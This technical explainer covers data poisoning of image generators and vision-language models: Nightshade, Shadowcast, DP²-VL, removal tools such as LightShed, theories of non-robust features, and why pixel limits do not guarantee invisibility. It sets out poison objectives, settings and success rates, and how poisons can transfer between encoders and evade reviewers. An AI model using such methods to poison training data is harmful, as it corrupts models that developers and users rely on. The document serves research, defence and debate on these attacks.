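Unlike in the example, the two models usually have different encoders. A generator's encoder learns to keep the detail that the decoder needs to rebuild the picture, while CLIP's learns to match pictures with texts. Shan and colleagues tried to filter out their poisons with a CLIP-type model that scored how well each image fitted its text. It caught only 47% of the poisons, even at a setting that rejected 10% of the clean pairs. They also had BLIP, an image-captioning model, write new texts for all the images. It often named the subject that people see, so the images with their new texts poisoned the generator almost as well as before. A VLM with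 a CLIP encoder would therefore probably still encode a Nightshade picture of a dog mostly as a dog, and training on it would do that VLM little harm.

### How Nightshade makes its images

To attack the word "dog", Shan and colleagues start from existing pictures of dogs with matching texts. They rank the texts by how close their features are to those of the word "dog", keep the top 5,000 and pick some of these at random. They then ask an unpoisoned generator for "a photo of cat" and use the results as target images, which they call anchors. With x for the dog picture, x_a for an anchor and δ for the perturbation, the attacker minimises

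‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖₂² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0)

The first term is the same squared feature distance as in the 2018 classifier attack. The second limits visible change using LPIPS, an estimate of how different two images look to people. The limit p is 0.07, so an altered picture that scores 0.05 incurs no penalty, while one that scores 0.09 adds 0.02α to the quantity the search minimizes. Unlike a limit of 8/255, this allows a large change to an individual pixel if the whole picture still scores as similar. The search takes 500 steps, or about 94 seconds per picture on one graphics card.

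The anchors are deliberately alike. Photographs of cats vary in pose, background and lighting, so the training updates they cause partly cancel out. Generated cats are closer to what the model already treats as a typical cat, so their updates reinforce each other. Shadowcast instead uses varied target images, which makes sense because its attack has to make a VLM misdescribe many different photographs of hamburgers, while an attack on a generator only has to make it draw any cat.

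### Why a hundred images can be enough

Shan and colleagues continued training three already trained generators, including SDXL, then the newest version of Stable Diffusion, on 100,000 clean image-text pairs plus the poisons. They also trained a smaller generator from scratch on a million pairs. They generated 1,000 pictures of each attacked concept and used a CLIP classifier to sort them. The attack success rate is the share that the classifier assigned to any other concept, so a picture of a horse also counts as a success against "dog". Unpoisoned generators scored below 8%.

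With 50 poisons, the success rate was 70% to 80%, and with 100 it was 85% on SDXL. Openly mislabelled pictures, such as cats with texts about dogs, needed about 750 examples to reach 85% on the pretrained generators. This difference does not refute the argument that a collision can work no better than a false caption, because the mislabelled pairs also lacked Nightshade's generated anchors and selected texts.

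Shan and colleagues attribute the low number of poisons to "concept sparsity", meaning that even in a huge training set, few images concern any one subject. They counted nouns in the texts of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million image-text pairs. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000, and "dog" appeared with about 0.1%. Counting images with related words as well, such as "puppy" and "wolf" for "dog", raises the shares, but for more than 92% of the nouns they stay below 0.2%. An attacker has to outweigh only the images related to the targeted subject.

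An experiment with the generator trained from scratch supports this. As Shan and colleagues added clean images related to a concept, the number of poison samples needed for a 90% success rate rose proportionally and was, on average, about 2% of the number of related clean images.

However, LAION-Aesthetic has about 600,000 images with the word "dog", so a 2% ratio would require at least 12,000 poisons for a generator trained on the whole collection. The figure of 50 to 100 comes from continued training on a much smaller set of 100,000 new pairs. If dogs are as common in that set as in LAION-Aesthetic, it contains only about 100 dogs, and 100 poisons would match them in number. The result is still striking because the pretrained generators had already learned each concept from nearly a million related images on average. It applies most directly to developers who update an existing generator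 with a modest amount of new data.

Concept sparsity may also help explain why 50 Shadowcast poisons could be enough. The 3,500 clean descriptions in those experiments covered all kinds of scenes, so probably few of them were about hamburgers or Donald Trump.

### Spread to related words

A user can't reliably avoid the poisoned word by choosing a similar one. Shan and colleagues measured how far other concepts were from the attacked one in the features of SDXL's text encoder, and how often the generator failed to draw them:

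| Distance from the attacked concept | Concepts tested | Success rate with 100 poisons | Success rate with 300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning "dog" also spoiled pictures of puppies and huskies. Poisoning "fantasy art" affected requests for a dragon or for a painting by the fantasy artist Michael Whelan, although neither request contains that phrase. The style of Van Gogh did not change. The rates in the last row are no higher than the error rate of an unpoisoned generator.

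Poisoning many concepts at once can damage the whole generator. When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 images each, SDXL's pictures matched their prompts less well than those of a generator from 2017, even for concepts they had not poisoned. With 500 poisoned concepts, the pictures scored little better than random noise. But poisoning 250 concepts required 25,000 images, a fifth of all the images in that training run, so it would be far harder than attacking a single concept.

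### Use by artists

Shan and colleagues offer Nightshade to artists as a defence against companies that train on their work without permission. Artists can join an opt-out list or use a website's robots.txt file to ask data-collecting programs to stay away, but companies can ignore both, and artists cannot reliably tell whether they have. The team said at launch that its goal was "not to break models, but to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", so that paying for licences becomes a viable alternative (MediaNama, 2024). Ben Zhao, one of the developers, said on a University of Chicago podcast that the tool gives "a little bit of teeth to copyright".

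Many artists wanted such a tool. In TRT World's *Artists employ tech weapons against AI copycats*, the illustrator Paloma McClain says she learned that several AI models had been trained on her art without credit or payment. She expected Nightshade to have a noticeable effect if enough artists used it. People downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days of its release. Nightshade and Glaze, the team's earlier tool against the imitation of an artist's style, have together reached nearly nine million downloads, according to the French article *Empoisonner les données d'une IA est-il un crime*.

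The main objection to poisoning is that it harms people who did nothing wrong. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* accepts that artists have a grievance but doubts that poisoning will solve it. It argues that large companies filter their data, while hospitals and banks may be easier to harm because their systems often use narrower datasets and fewer checks. This concern is about data poisoning in general. Nightshade most directly affects the generator's users, who get a cat when they ask for a dog and usually had no say in how the company collected its data.

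The legal position of individuals who poison data is also unclear, and US or UK computer misuse laws may apply, according to SoylentNews' *In the face of rampant AI, is 'data poisoning' a new form*, a reposted essay. The essay compares data poisoning to civil disobedience, which philosophers have defended where lawful practices cause serious injustice.

Nightshade can benefit artists only if a company can't remove the alterations and keep the pictures. Shan and colleagues argue that artists would benefit even if the company detected and discarded every altered image, because it would no longer be training on those artists' work.

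### Detecting and removing the alterations

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, did both. They trained a detector on altered images they had made themselves, which was possible because anyone can run the protection tools. The detector recognised 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones.

LightShed contains a network that reconstructs only the perturbation in a picture. The reconstruction is nearly blank for a clean picture but contains a pattern for an altered one. LightShed measures the reconstruction's entropy, which is higher when pixel values are more varied. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed subtracts the pattern from the picture. Foerster says in the University of Cambridge's account of the work that artists need to know they are still at risk, and calls for better tools made with them in mind.

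A company may not even need a specialised detector. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) removed the protection of six other schemes by giving the altered pictures to ordinary image-editing models with instructions such as "Denoise this image". They also point out that the person protecting a picture has only one chance, because anyone who has saved a copy can try every removal method that appears later.

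In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (December 2025), Martin, Chan and Ma examined why LightShed finds these alterations so easily. They broke pictures down into wave patterns of different widths and directions. Nightshade and Glaze mostly strengthened or weakened waves in directions already prominent in the picture, such as those of its edges and shading, whereas random noise would add waves in all directions. This regularity makes a perturbation less conspicuous but also easier for a network to learn and reconstruct.

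Other parts of the study are less convincing. To find out where the perturbations depend on the picture, Martin and colleagues blacked out one patch of the clean image at a time and measured the average difference between the result and the altered image. Blacking out a bright patch creates a large difference whatever the perturbation is, so the maps mostly show where the picture is bright. Martin and colleagues acknowledge this problem for smooth objects.

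They also found that altered pictures stay grouped by subject in feature space, and concluded that the tools don't change a picture's meaning there. But they used LightShed's features, while Nightshade aims to change the features of a generator's encoder. The test also covered only nine pictures, each in one clean and three altered versions. Their detection rates of 93.8% for Nightshade and 50% for Glaze appear to come from artificial mixtures of each tool's perturbation with various masks, so these rates can't be compared with LightShed's 99.98%.

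A developer could in principle train a similar detector on Shadowcast poisons, which anyone can make with a published encoder. The detector's success would depend on whether those perturbations are as regular as Nightshade's.

### Pushing private photographs away from their own features

In March 2026, Miao and colleagues published a photo protection method for people who don't want a VLM to recognise them. Someone could collect a person's photographs from social media, add text with the person's name and relationships, and fine-tune a VLM on both. Anyone who later showed the model a new photograph of that person could learn these details.

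Nightshade moves a picture's features towards those of another concept, but this method, DP²-VL, needs no second picture. It takes the features z that the connector produces for the unaltered photograph and uses the opposite direction, −z, as its target. With c for the cosine similarity between the altered and the original features, and c′ for that between the altered features and the target, it minimises

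exp(αc) − β log((c′ + 1)/2 + ξ)

subject to a limit of 8/255 on every pixel change. The tiny constant ξ prevents the logarithm of zero. Miao and colleagues set α to 10 and β to 1. If the target is exactly opposite, c′ = −c. At c = 0.5, the first term is about 148 and the second about 1.4, so the search mainly pushes the features away from where they started. At c = −0.5, the terms are about 0.007 and 0.3, and the second keeps pulling the features towards the target.

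The target in DP²-VL doesn't correspond to any particular subject, and the VLM learns to connect the owner's name with features that new photographs of the owner are unlikely to have. If the owner moved the photographs towards pictures of dogs instead, the VLM might learn to call dogs by the owner's name.

Altering all the training photographs cut LLaVA-1.5's identification rate from 94% to 2%, and from 95% to 7% with more pointed questions, such as one about the person's professional identity. But when Miao and colleagues left a fifth of the photographs unaltered, the model still identified the person in 51% of cases, or 66% with the pointed questions. Nightshade can work with a small number of altered pictures because it adds a false association, whereas a person who wants to stay unrecognised has to prevent a true one, which the model can learn from a few unaltered photographs. Old posts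 and photographs shared by friends would therefore seriously weaken the protection.

Cleaning the photographs before training also weakens the protection. JPEG compression at quality 50 raised the identification rate from 2% to 24%, and cleaning with an image generator raised it to 28%, both still far below 94%. Strong blurring raised the rate to 32%, but the model then tended to repeat what it had memorised regardless of the picture, so part of this increase may not come from recognition.

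The method also kept identification rates at about 3% on Qwen-VL and 5% on MiniGPT-v2, but Miao and colleagues made new alterations for each model, using its own encoder and connector. The results therefore don't show how well a version made for one model protects against another. This matters because an owner who posts a photograph online has to choose one version without knowing which model someone will train.

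## Why a small pixel change can imitate another concept

All the methods above, whether for classifiers, VLMs or image generators, rely on small pixel changes that move an image's features a long way. This is possible partly because an image has so many pixels that small changes to them can add up. The rest of the explanation involves the patterns that networks learn from photographs, and researchers disagree about that part.

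### How small changes add up

A linear detector multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds the results:

s(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ

Suppose a high score means "hamburger". An attacker with a budget of ε raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that this sum grows with the number of pixel values, even if ε stays the same.

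An image of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 values across its three color channels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every weight is 1 or −1, changing each value by up to 8/255 can raise the score by as much as 8/255 × 338,688, or about 10,600. If pixel values in ordinary pictures vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score has a standard deviation of 0.25 × √338,688, or about 145. The attacker can therefore raise the score by about 73 standard deviations.

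The attacker's changes all push the score in the same direction, so their combined effect grows in proportion to the number of values, n. Independent variations partly cancel out, so their combined effect grows only with √n. The ratio of the first effect to the second is (ε/σ)√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a pixel value. This ratio would be about 7 for a small CIFAR-10 picture. In the larger image, changing one value in nine by a single brightness level would be enough to move the score by as much as it naturally varies.

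Random noise has a much smaller effect. If each value goes up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically changes by about 18. For the same reason, training with random noise gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with added noise, and it still mislabelled 86.2% of deliberately altered digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

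Feature collision has to move many features at once, which may require opposite changes to the same pixel. Suppose the attacker wants to move 100 unrelated detectors of this kind, each in a chosen direction, and changes every pixel in the direction that helps most of them. Each score then moves by about √(2/(100π)), or 8%, of the full 10,600. That is still almost six times its natural variation, and with 1,000 detectors the shift would be 1.8 times.

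### Why photographs are different

Treating pixels as independent is a simplification, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Suppose that each block of 16 × 16 pixels has a single value per colour channel, and that the weights within a block are equal. The image then has 1,323 independent values. The score's natural variation rises to about 2,330, and the attacker can move the score by 4.6 times its natural variation, down from 73 times when the pixels were independent.

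Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the linear argument on similar grounds. They argue that the detector's ordinary output grows with the number of pixels just as the attacker's effect on that output does, so the ratio stays constant. To test this, they enlarged pictures of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. Making a linear classifier mislabel 99% of the digits took almost the same change per pixel at both sizes.

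They also constructed two classes of images that a linear classifier separates without this weakness. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier does not use the left half. To change its output, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, which anyone would notice.

High dimension alone is therefore not enough. The detector also has to give large weights to patterns that hardly vary in ordinary pictures. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, a and b, always have the same value, 0.2 in dark pictures and 0.8 in bright ones. Two detectors both call a picture bright if its score exceeds 1:

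s₁ = a + b

s₂ = (a + b) + 20(a − b)

Both scores are 0.4 for ordinary dark pictures and 1.6 for ordinary bright ones, so no test on ordinary pictures can distinguish the two scores. An attacker then changes a bright picture's pixel values from (0.8, 0.8) to (0.77, 0.83), which is within a budget of 8/255 per pixel. The first score stays at 1.6, but the second falls to 0.4, the score of a dark picture.

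Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. They show that it can make a linear classifier arbitrarily sensitive without reducing its accuracy. In their experiments, overfitting, or learning accidental details of the training pictures, caused the strongest effects. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced these effects.

Deep networks are not linear, although many of their components nearly are. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significant non-linear behaviour even within a small change to the image, and more of it in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The sum of absolute weights is therefore only a first approximation for a real encoder, and an attacker gets better results by recalculating the gradient after each small step, as PGD does.

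One can also compare changes in an encoder's features without assuming linearity. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, use the ratio

R(F) = E[ max ‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ] / E[ ‖F(x₁) − F(x₂)‖₂ ]

where E stands for an average over ordinary pictures. The numerator is the farthest that a permitted change can move a picture's features, and the denominator is the distance between the features of two ordinary pictures. If R is 0.1, the attacker can cover only a tenth of the typical distance. If it is 1 or more, the features can move far enough to reach another picture's, though they may not be able to move in the right direction.

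### Patterns that help a network but not a person

In the two-pixel example, the difference a − b is useless for telling dark pictures from bright ones. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that networks learn many of the fragile patterns in real photographs because those patterns are useful.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into one number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Each number in an encoder's vectors is a feature in this sense. They scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With y = 1 for a hamburger and y = −1 for a salad, a feature is useful if, for some positive ρ,

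E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if it still points to the correct class after the worst permitted change δ, so that for some positive γ,

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push this second average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class. For a linear feature and a budget of ε per pixel value, the average after the attack is

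E[ y · f(x) ] − ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Because of the scaling, the first term cannot exceed 1. For the two hamburger detectors above, the second term would be 73 with independent pixels and 4.6 with blocks, so both would be non-robust, however well they predicted the label. If all the pixels in a picture became brighter or darker together, the second term for a detector of overall brightness would be about 0.13, so that feature could be robust.

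To test whether non-robust features are useful in practice, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which the pixel changes, rather than the visible objects, matched the labels. For every training picture, they chose a new class, altered the picture slightly until a normally trained classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the results look like normal pictures with wrong labels.

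They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. In one version they chose the new classes at random, and in another they followed a fixed rule, such as always turning "bird" into "cat". They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
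|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With the fixed rule, every picture labelled "cat" might show a bird. A network that learned from the visible birds would label ordinary birds as cats and get almost everything wrong. The new network instead classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, whereas guessing would give 10%. It must have learned from the pixel changes what distinguishes cats.

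Another of their experiments used nearly the same objective as feature collision. They altered one picture until the inputs it produced to the classifier's final layer were close to those of a second picture, then gave it the second picture's label. The formula sets no limit on pixel changes, but the results mostly still looked like the starting pictures. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. A new network trained only on such pictures classified 81.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 94.1% after normal training. The alterations had therefore added much of the information a network needs to recognise the second picture's class.

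*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim about non-robust features beyond these test collections to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) examines whether such features can mislead a network without an attack, and identifies ordinary test images on which robust networks do better than standard ones.

### What a poison takes from its target

Ilyas and colleagues labeled each picture to match its pixel changes instead of what people see. A clean-label poison has the label people would expect, although its pixel changes imitate another concept.

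The altered photograph of a salad keeps its robust features, such as the shapes and colours of the vegetables, which a reviewer relies on. The perturbation adds non-robust features of hamburgers, and the caption teaches the model to connect them with healthy food. An unaltered photograph of a hamburger contains the same non-robust features, so the model may describe it as healthy.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) derived this kind of poisoning from the results of Ilyas and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 classes are numbered from 0 to 9, and every picture of class Y is altered towards class Y + 1, with class 9 going to class 0. A network trained on these pictures with the label Y + 1 classifies 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. Subtracting 1 from every training label gives each picture its true label Y again and changes nothing else in training, so the network's answers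 should move down by one too. It would then place 43.7% of ordinary pictures one class too low, calling cats birds and dogs deer, for example, although every label it trained on was correct.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, tested this kind of attack. They altered all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures by at most 8/255 per pixel value, so that an existing classifier mislabelled them, but kept the correct labels. New networks trained from scratch on these pictures:

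| Training pictures for a new ResNet-18 | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.56% |
| With random noise of the same maximum size | 90.52% |
| Altered, with correct labels | 6.25% |
| Altered, with the labels that the existing classifier gave them | 75.69% |

The noise result shows that a disturbance of this size does not always spoil training. The 6.25% accuracy is below the 10% expected from guessing, so the network had learned false associations. It fitted the altered pictures almost perfectly but classified only about 6% of the unaltered originals correctly. Changing the labels to match the perturbations restored most of the accuracy, as expected if the perturbations contained useful features of other classes.

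Fowl and colleagues also altered all the pictures of each class towards one other class. After training on pictures of dogs altered towards "cat", the network classified ordinary pictures of cats as dogs. Shadowcast is designed to cause the same kind of error in a VLM. On ImageNet, this version reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while an attack that did not specify the wrong class reduced it only to 36.63%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the unspecified attack pushes pictures into relatively few classes, so its perturbations are less helpful for telling the labels apart and the network does not use them.

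The main limitation is that Fowl and colleagues altered the whole training set. When they left a tenth of the CIFAR-10 pictures unaltered, the network reached 85.34% accuracy, slightly more than the 82.30% it reached when trained on that tenth alone. The poisons did no harm because the network could learn from about 500 clean pictures per class. In a face-recognition test, however, they altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%.

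A small share of poisoned images can therefore be effective if the training data includes few unaltered pictures of the same subject, as was probably the case with Shadowcast. The main difficulty in these experiments was that each network had to learn the non-robust features from scratch, which Shadowcast also avoided because its encoder was frozen.

### Other explanations for the relabelling results

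Some robust features may have helped in the experiment with random labels. If the search makes a picture look slightly more like a cat, a network can learn from that resemblance. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear model using only robust features and reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. With labels changed by a fixed rule, the same method reached 6.81%, which is below chance. The 43.7% accuracy from the fixed-rule experiment is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% from the random-label experiment.

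In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) doubted that the perturbations were needed. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, had it label the training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures with their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test pictures correctly. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the first network, so the second partly copies it.

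Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying of this kind also works through useful features. If the first network labels a horse on green grass as a frog, the second can learn that green backgrounds often go with frogs, which is also true of the test pictures. A network can therefore learn from wrong labels without relying on tiny or invisible patterns. The results of Fowl and colleagues are harder to explain this way because their labels were correct, so only the perturbations could have taught the network to confuse cats with dogs.

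Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature, because for every robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all ordinary pictures. In the two-pixel example above, s₂ counts as useful and non-robust, although only its robust part, a + b, is useful. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows such cases but argue that their experiment excludes them, because an attack on s₂ would change only the useless part, and a network trained on the resulting pictures could not classify ordinary ones correctly.

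### Flaws of a single model

A perturbation can also exploit a flaw, or "bug", that exists in only one network. Nakkiran showed this by searching for altered pictures that fooled one ResNet-18 but that ten others, trained from different random weights, still classified correctly. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, these pictures fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For pictures made with ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

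Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with labels changed by a fixed rule. A network trained on pictures made with ordinary PGD reached 23.7% accuracy on the normal test set, while one trained on pictures based on flaws reached 2.5%. The second network learned almost nothing useful from the perturbations and instead learned to connect the visible objects with their wrong labels.

Even with ordinary PGD, the new network gave the label matching the visible object in 40.4% of cases, more often than it gave the label matching the perturbation. Nakkiran used only 10 search steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250. Still, the result shows that a network trained from scratch does not always rely more on the hidden pattern than on the visible one.

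Engstrom and colleagues accept that flaws of this kind exist, but claim that useful non-robust features exist too, so removing the flaws would not end such attacks. It is still unclear how often an ordinary attack relies on the flaws and how often it relies on these features.

Crawford and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10. They trained five copies of a ResNet-50 from different random weights, attacked one, and gave the altered pictures to the other four. Their score is the change in the four networks' average prediction, divided by the typical difference between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score of 1 means the altered picture affects the other networks as much as a real change of class would. A score near 0 means the attack has exploited a flaw in the first network.

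Among successful attacks, the share with a score below 0.1 was 64.3% at a limit of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The attack therefore relied mostly on flaws when the changes were very small, but at 8/255, the limit Shadowcast uses, it almost always changed features that the other copies had also learned. However, these copies had the same architecture and training data, so they were probably more alike than the encoders of two different VLMs.

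Crawford and colleagues also randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured altered pictures. The pictures made with ordinary PGD kept their false class 95.1% of the time, while those that exploited flaws kept it only 3.9% of the time and usually returned to the correct class. Shadowcast's poisons still worked when the model trained on randomly resized and cropped versions, so by this standard they behave more like pictures with shared features.

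### Features that depend on the training method

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raise a different objection. They agree that non-robust features help a classifier that learns from labels, but they doubt that these features have much value for other kinds of learning. Using label-trained classifiers, they made one set of pictures containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. They then trained encoders on each set with four methods:

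- supervised learning from category labels
- contrastive learning, which gives two altered versions of the same picture similar features
- masked image modelling, which fills in hidden parts of a picture
- diffusion, which removes noise from a picture

Finally, they trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised learning but only 0.074 with contrastive learning. The ratio for robust features with contrastive learning was 0.775.

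Attacks followed the same pattern. Pictures altered to fool one network often fooled another with a different architecture if both had learned from labels, but they rarely fooled a network trained with another method, even if it had the same architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one learning method.

Such shortcuts are still enough for poisoning if the attacker's and developer's encoders share them. The contrastive method that Li and colleagues tested compares pictures only with other pictures. They did not test CLIP's method, which matches pictures with texts, so the low figures may not apply to the encoders in VLMs.

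### Whether a poison works on another encoder

If the developer freezes the same encoder that the attacker used, all three explanations predict that a close collision will work, whether it relies on a useful pattern or a flaw. The predictions differ when the developer uses another encoder:

| What the perturbation exploits | Same encoder, frozen | Another encoder, trained by a similar method | Another encoder, trained by a different method |
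|---|---|---|---|
| Generally useful features of the pictures | works | works | works |
| Shortcuts tied to a training method | works | works | works poorly |
| Flaws of one encoder | works | fails | fails |

Shadowcast's black-box results suggest that flaws in individual encoders are not the only explanation. The poisons that Xu and colleagues made with other VLMs usually worked on LLaVA-1.5, though less well. This would make sense if part of each perturbation exploited features that the encoders share and the rest worked on only one encoder. The experiment does not show whether the shared features are generally useful or are shortcuts, because Xu and colleagues did not vary the encoders' training methods while keeping everything else the same.

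Experiments on classifiers also link transfer to shared features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the pictures whose labels they had changed by a fixed rule. Attacks built against the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. Shared features may also explain why using several substitute networks improved simple collision in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, since a perturbation that has to work on several networks at once cannot rely mainly on a flaw in one.

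*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves, for a simple case, that two networks can give the same outputs through different internal representations. An attack on one network's representations then fails on the other, while an attack on their shared input transfers. Feature collision has elements of both, because the attacker chooses the perturbation using one encoder's features but submits an image, which the second encoder converts into its own features. The proof therefore does not imply that feature collisions will fail to transfer.

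The two encoders therefore do not need the same coordinates. Suppose the second encoder's features are a rotated version of the first's, F₂(x) = Q F₁(x), where Q is a rotation. Then

‖F₂(x_p) − F₂(x_o)‖₂ = ‖F₁(x_p) − F₁(x_o)‖₂

and the collision is just as close in the second encoder, although every individual number may be different. It fails if the second encoder doesn't respond to the patterns that made the salad resemble a hamburger in the first.

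A researcher could adapt Nakkiran's method to test this on VLMs by searching for a collision in one encoder while keeping the picture's features in several others close to those of a salad. If the search succeeded, the poison should work on a model with the first encoder and fail on models with the others. A developer could avoid such a poison by changing encoders, but that would protect much less against poisons that exploit shared features.

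## What pixel limits and similarity scores say about visibility

A poisoned image that works on the encoder must also go unnoticed by anyone who looks at the training data. Papers on these attacks often call their pixel changes "imperceptible", and as evidence they give a limit on the size of the changes or a score for how similar the altered image is to the original. Neither kind of evidence requires a person to look at the images.

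### What a limit of 8/255 guarantees

No colour value changes by more than eight brightness levels, so the average brightness of any region can't change by more than eight either, and the difference between two neighbouring pixels can change by at most 16. An object that differs from its background by much more than 16 levels therefore can't disappear.

The limit does not restrict the pattern of the changes. An attacker could write a word across a clear sky by lowering the pixel values along the letters by eight levels and raising the rest by eight. The letters would be 16 levels darker than the sky around them, and most people could probably read them, but the picture would still be within the limit.

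Tanay and Griffin trace this way of measuring changes to how digital devices round brightness to whole levels and so lose very small differences. They call it a "reasonable but arbitrary choice", because people also respond to the number of pixels that change. The rounding argument applies to changes of up to half a level, and a limit of eight levels is 16 times as large.

Later researchers often adopted such limits without checking them. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks, 27 of which measured changes by a pixel norm. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception. The rest gave no justification.

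### The same change on sky and on grass

How easily people see a pattern depends on its contrast and fineness. Suppose a perturbation adds stripes with pixel values of 172 and 188 to a sky with a pixel value of 180. On a typical monitor, their contrast (the difference in emitted light divided by the sum) is about 10%. Under good conditions, people can see stripes with a contrast below 1% if a few pairs of light and dark stripes fit into one degree of the visual field. The ability to see faint patterns, called contrast sensitivity, drops steeply as the stripes get finer.

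At a normal distance from a desktop monitor, one degree of the visual field covers about 40 pixels. Stripes one pixel wide therefore form 20 light-dark pairs per degree, which are hard to see at low contrast. If a reviewer enlarges the picture four times, there are only five pairs per degree, close to where sight is most sensitive. The same file can therefore look clean as a thumbnail and grainy when enlarged.

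Texture also hides changes. A faint pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern of similar fineness and direction, an effect vision scientists call masking. Grass therefore hides faint changes better than a clear sky does, because grass has fine edges in many directions and the sky has almost none.

For a rough comparison, suppose each colour value changes by a random whole number from −8 to 8, which gives the changes a standard deviation of about 4.9 levels. In a patch of sky whose values have a standard deviation of 1, the changes raise it to √(1² + 4.9²), or about 5. In a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 30, they raise it only to 30.4. Under the same limit, the sky becomes five times as uneven, while the grass becomes only about 1% more uneven.

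A search that has only a fixed pixel limit has no reason to spare the sky.

### Norms and the signal-to-noise ratio

A limit such as 8/255 caps the largest-change norm, ‖x − x′‖∞, where x and x′ are the two pictures. The other common norm is the Euclidean distance. For pictures with n colour values each, it adds up n squared differences:

‖x − x′‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

The largest-change norm does not depend on how many values change. When Sen and colleagues changed the red value of a single pixel by 128 levels, 16 times the usual budget, many participants saw no difference.

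Euclidean distance adds up all the changes but ignores where they are. Slightly rotating or shifting a picture changes nearly every pixel value but barely changes how the picture looks. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two such examples with distances of at least 15.8, out of a maximum of 55.4 for pictures of that size. A pixel limit of 8/255 would allow a distance of at most 1.7. Pictures that look different can also be close together. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows handwritten digits that are closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of themselves.

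The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the Euclidean distance on another scale. One first divides the distance by √n, which gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical change per colour value. With brightness running from 0 to 1,

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(1 / RMSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a smaller error. The poisoned photographs of politicians in *DPOison-VL* have an RMSE of 0.0190, or 4.8 brightness levels. Their PSNR is therefore 20 × log₁₀(1 / 0.0190), or 34.4 dB.

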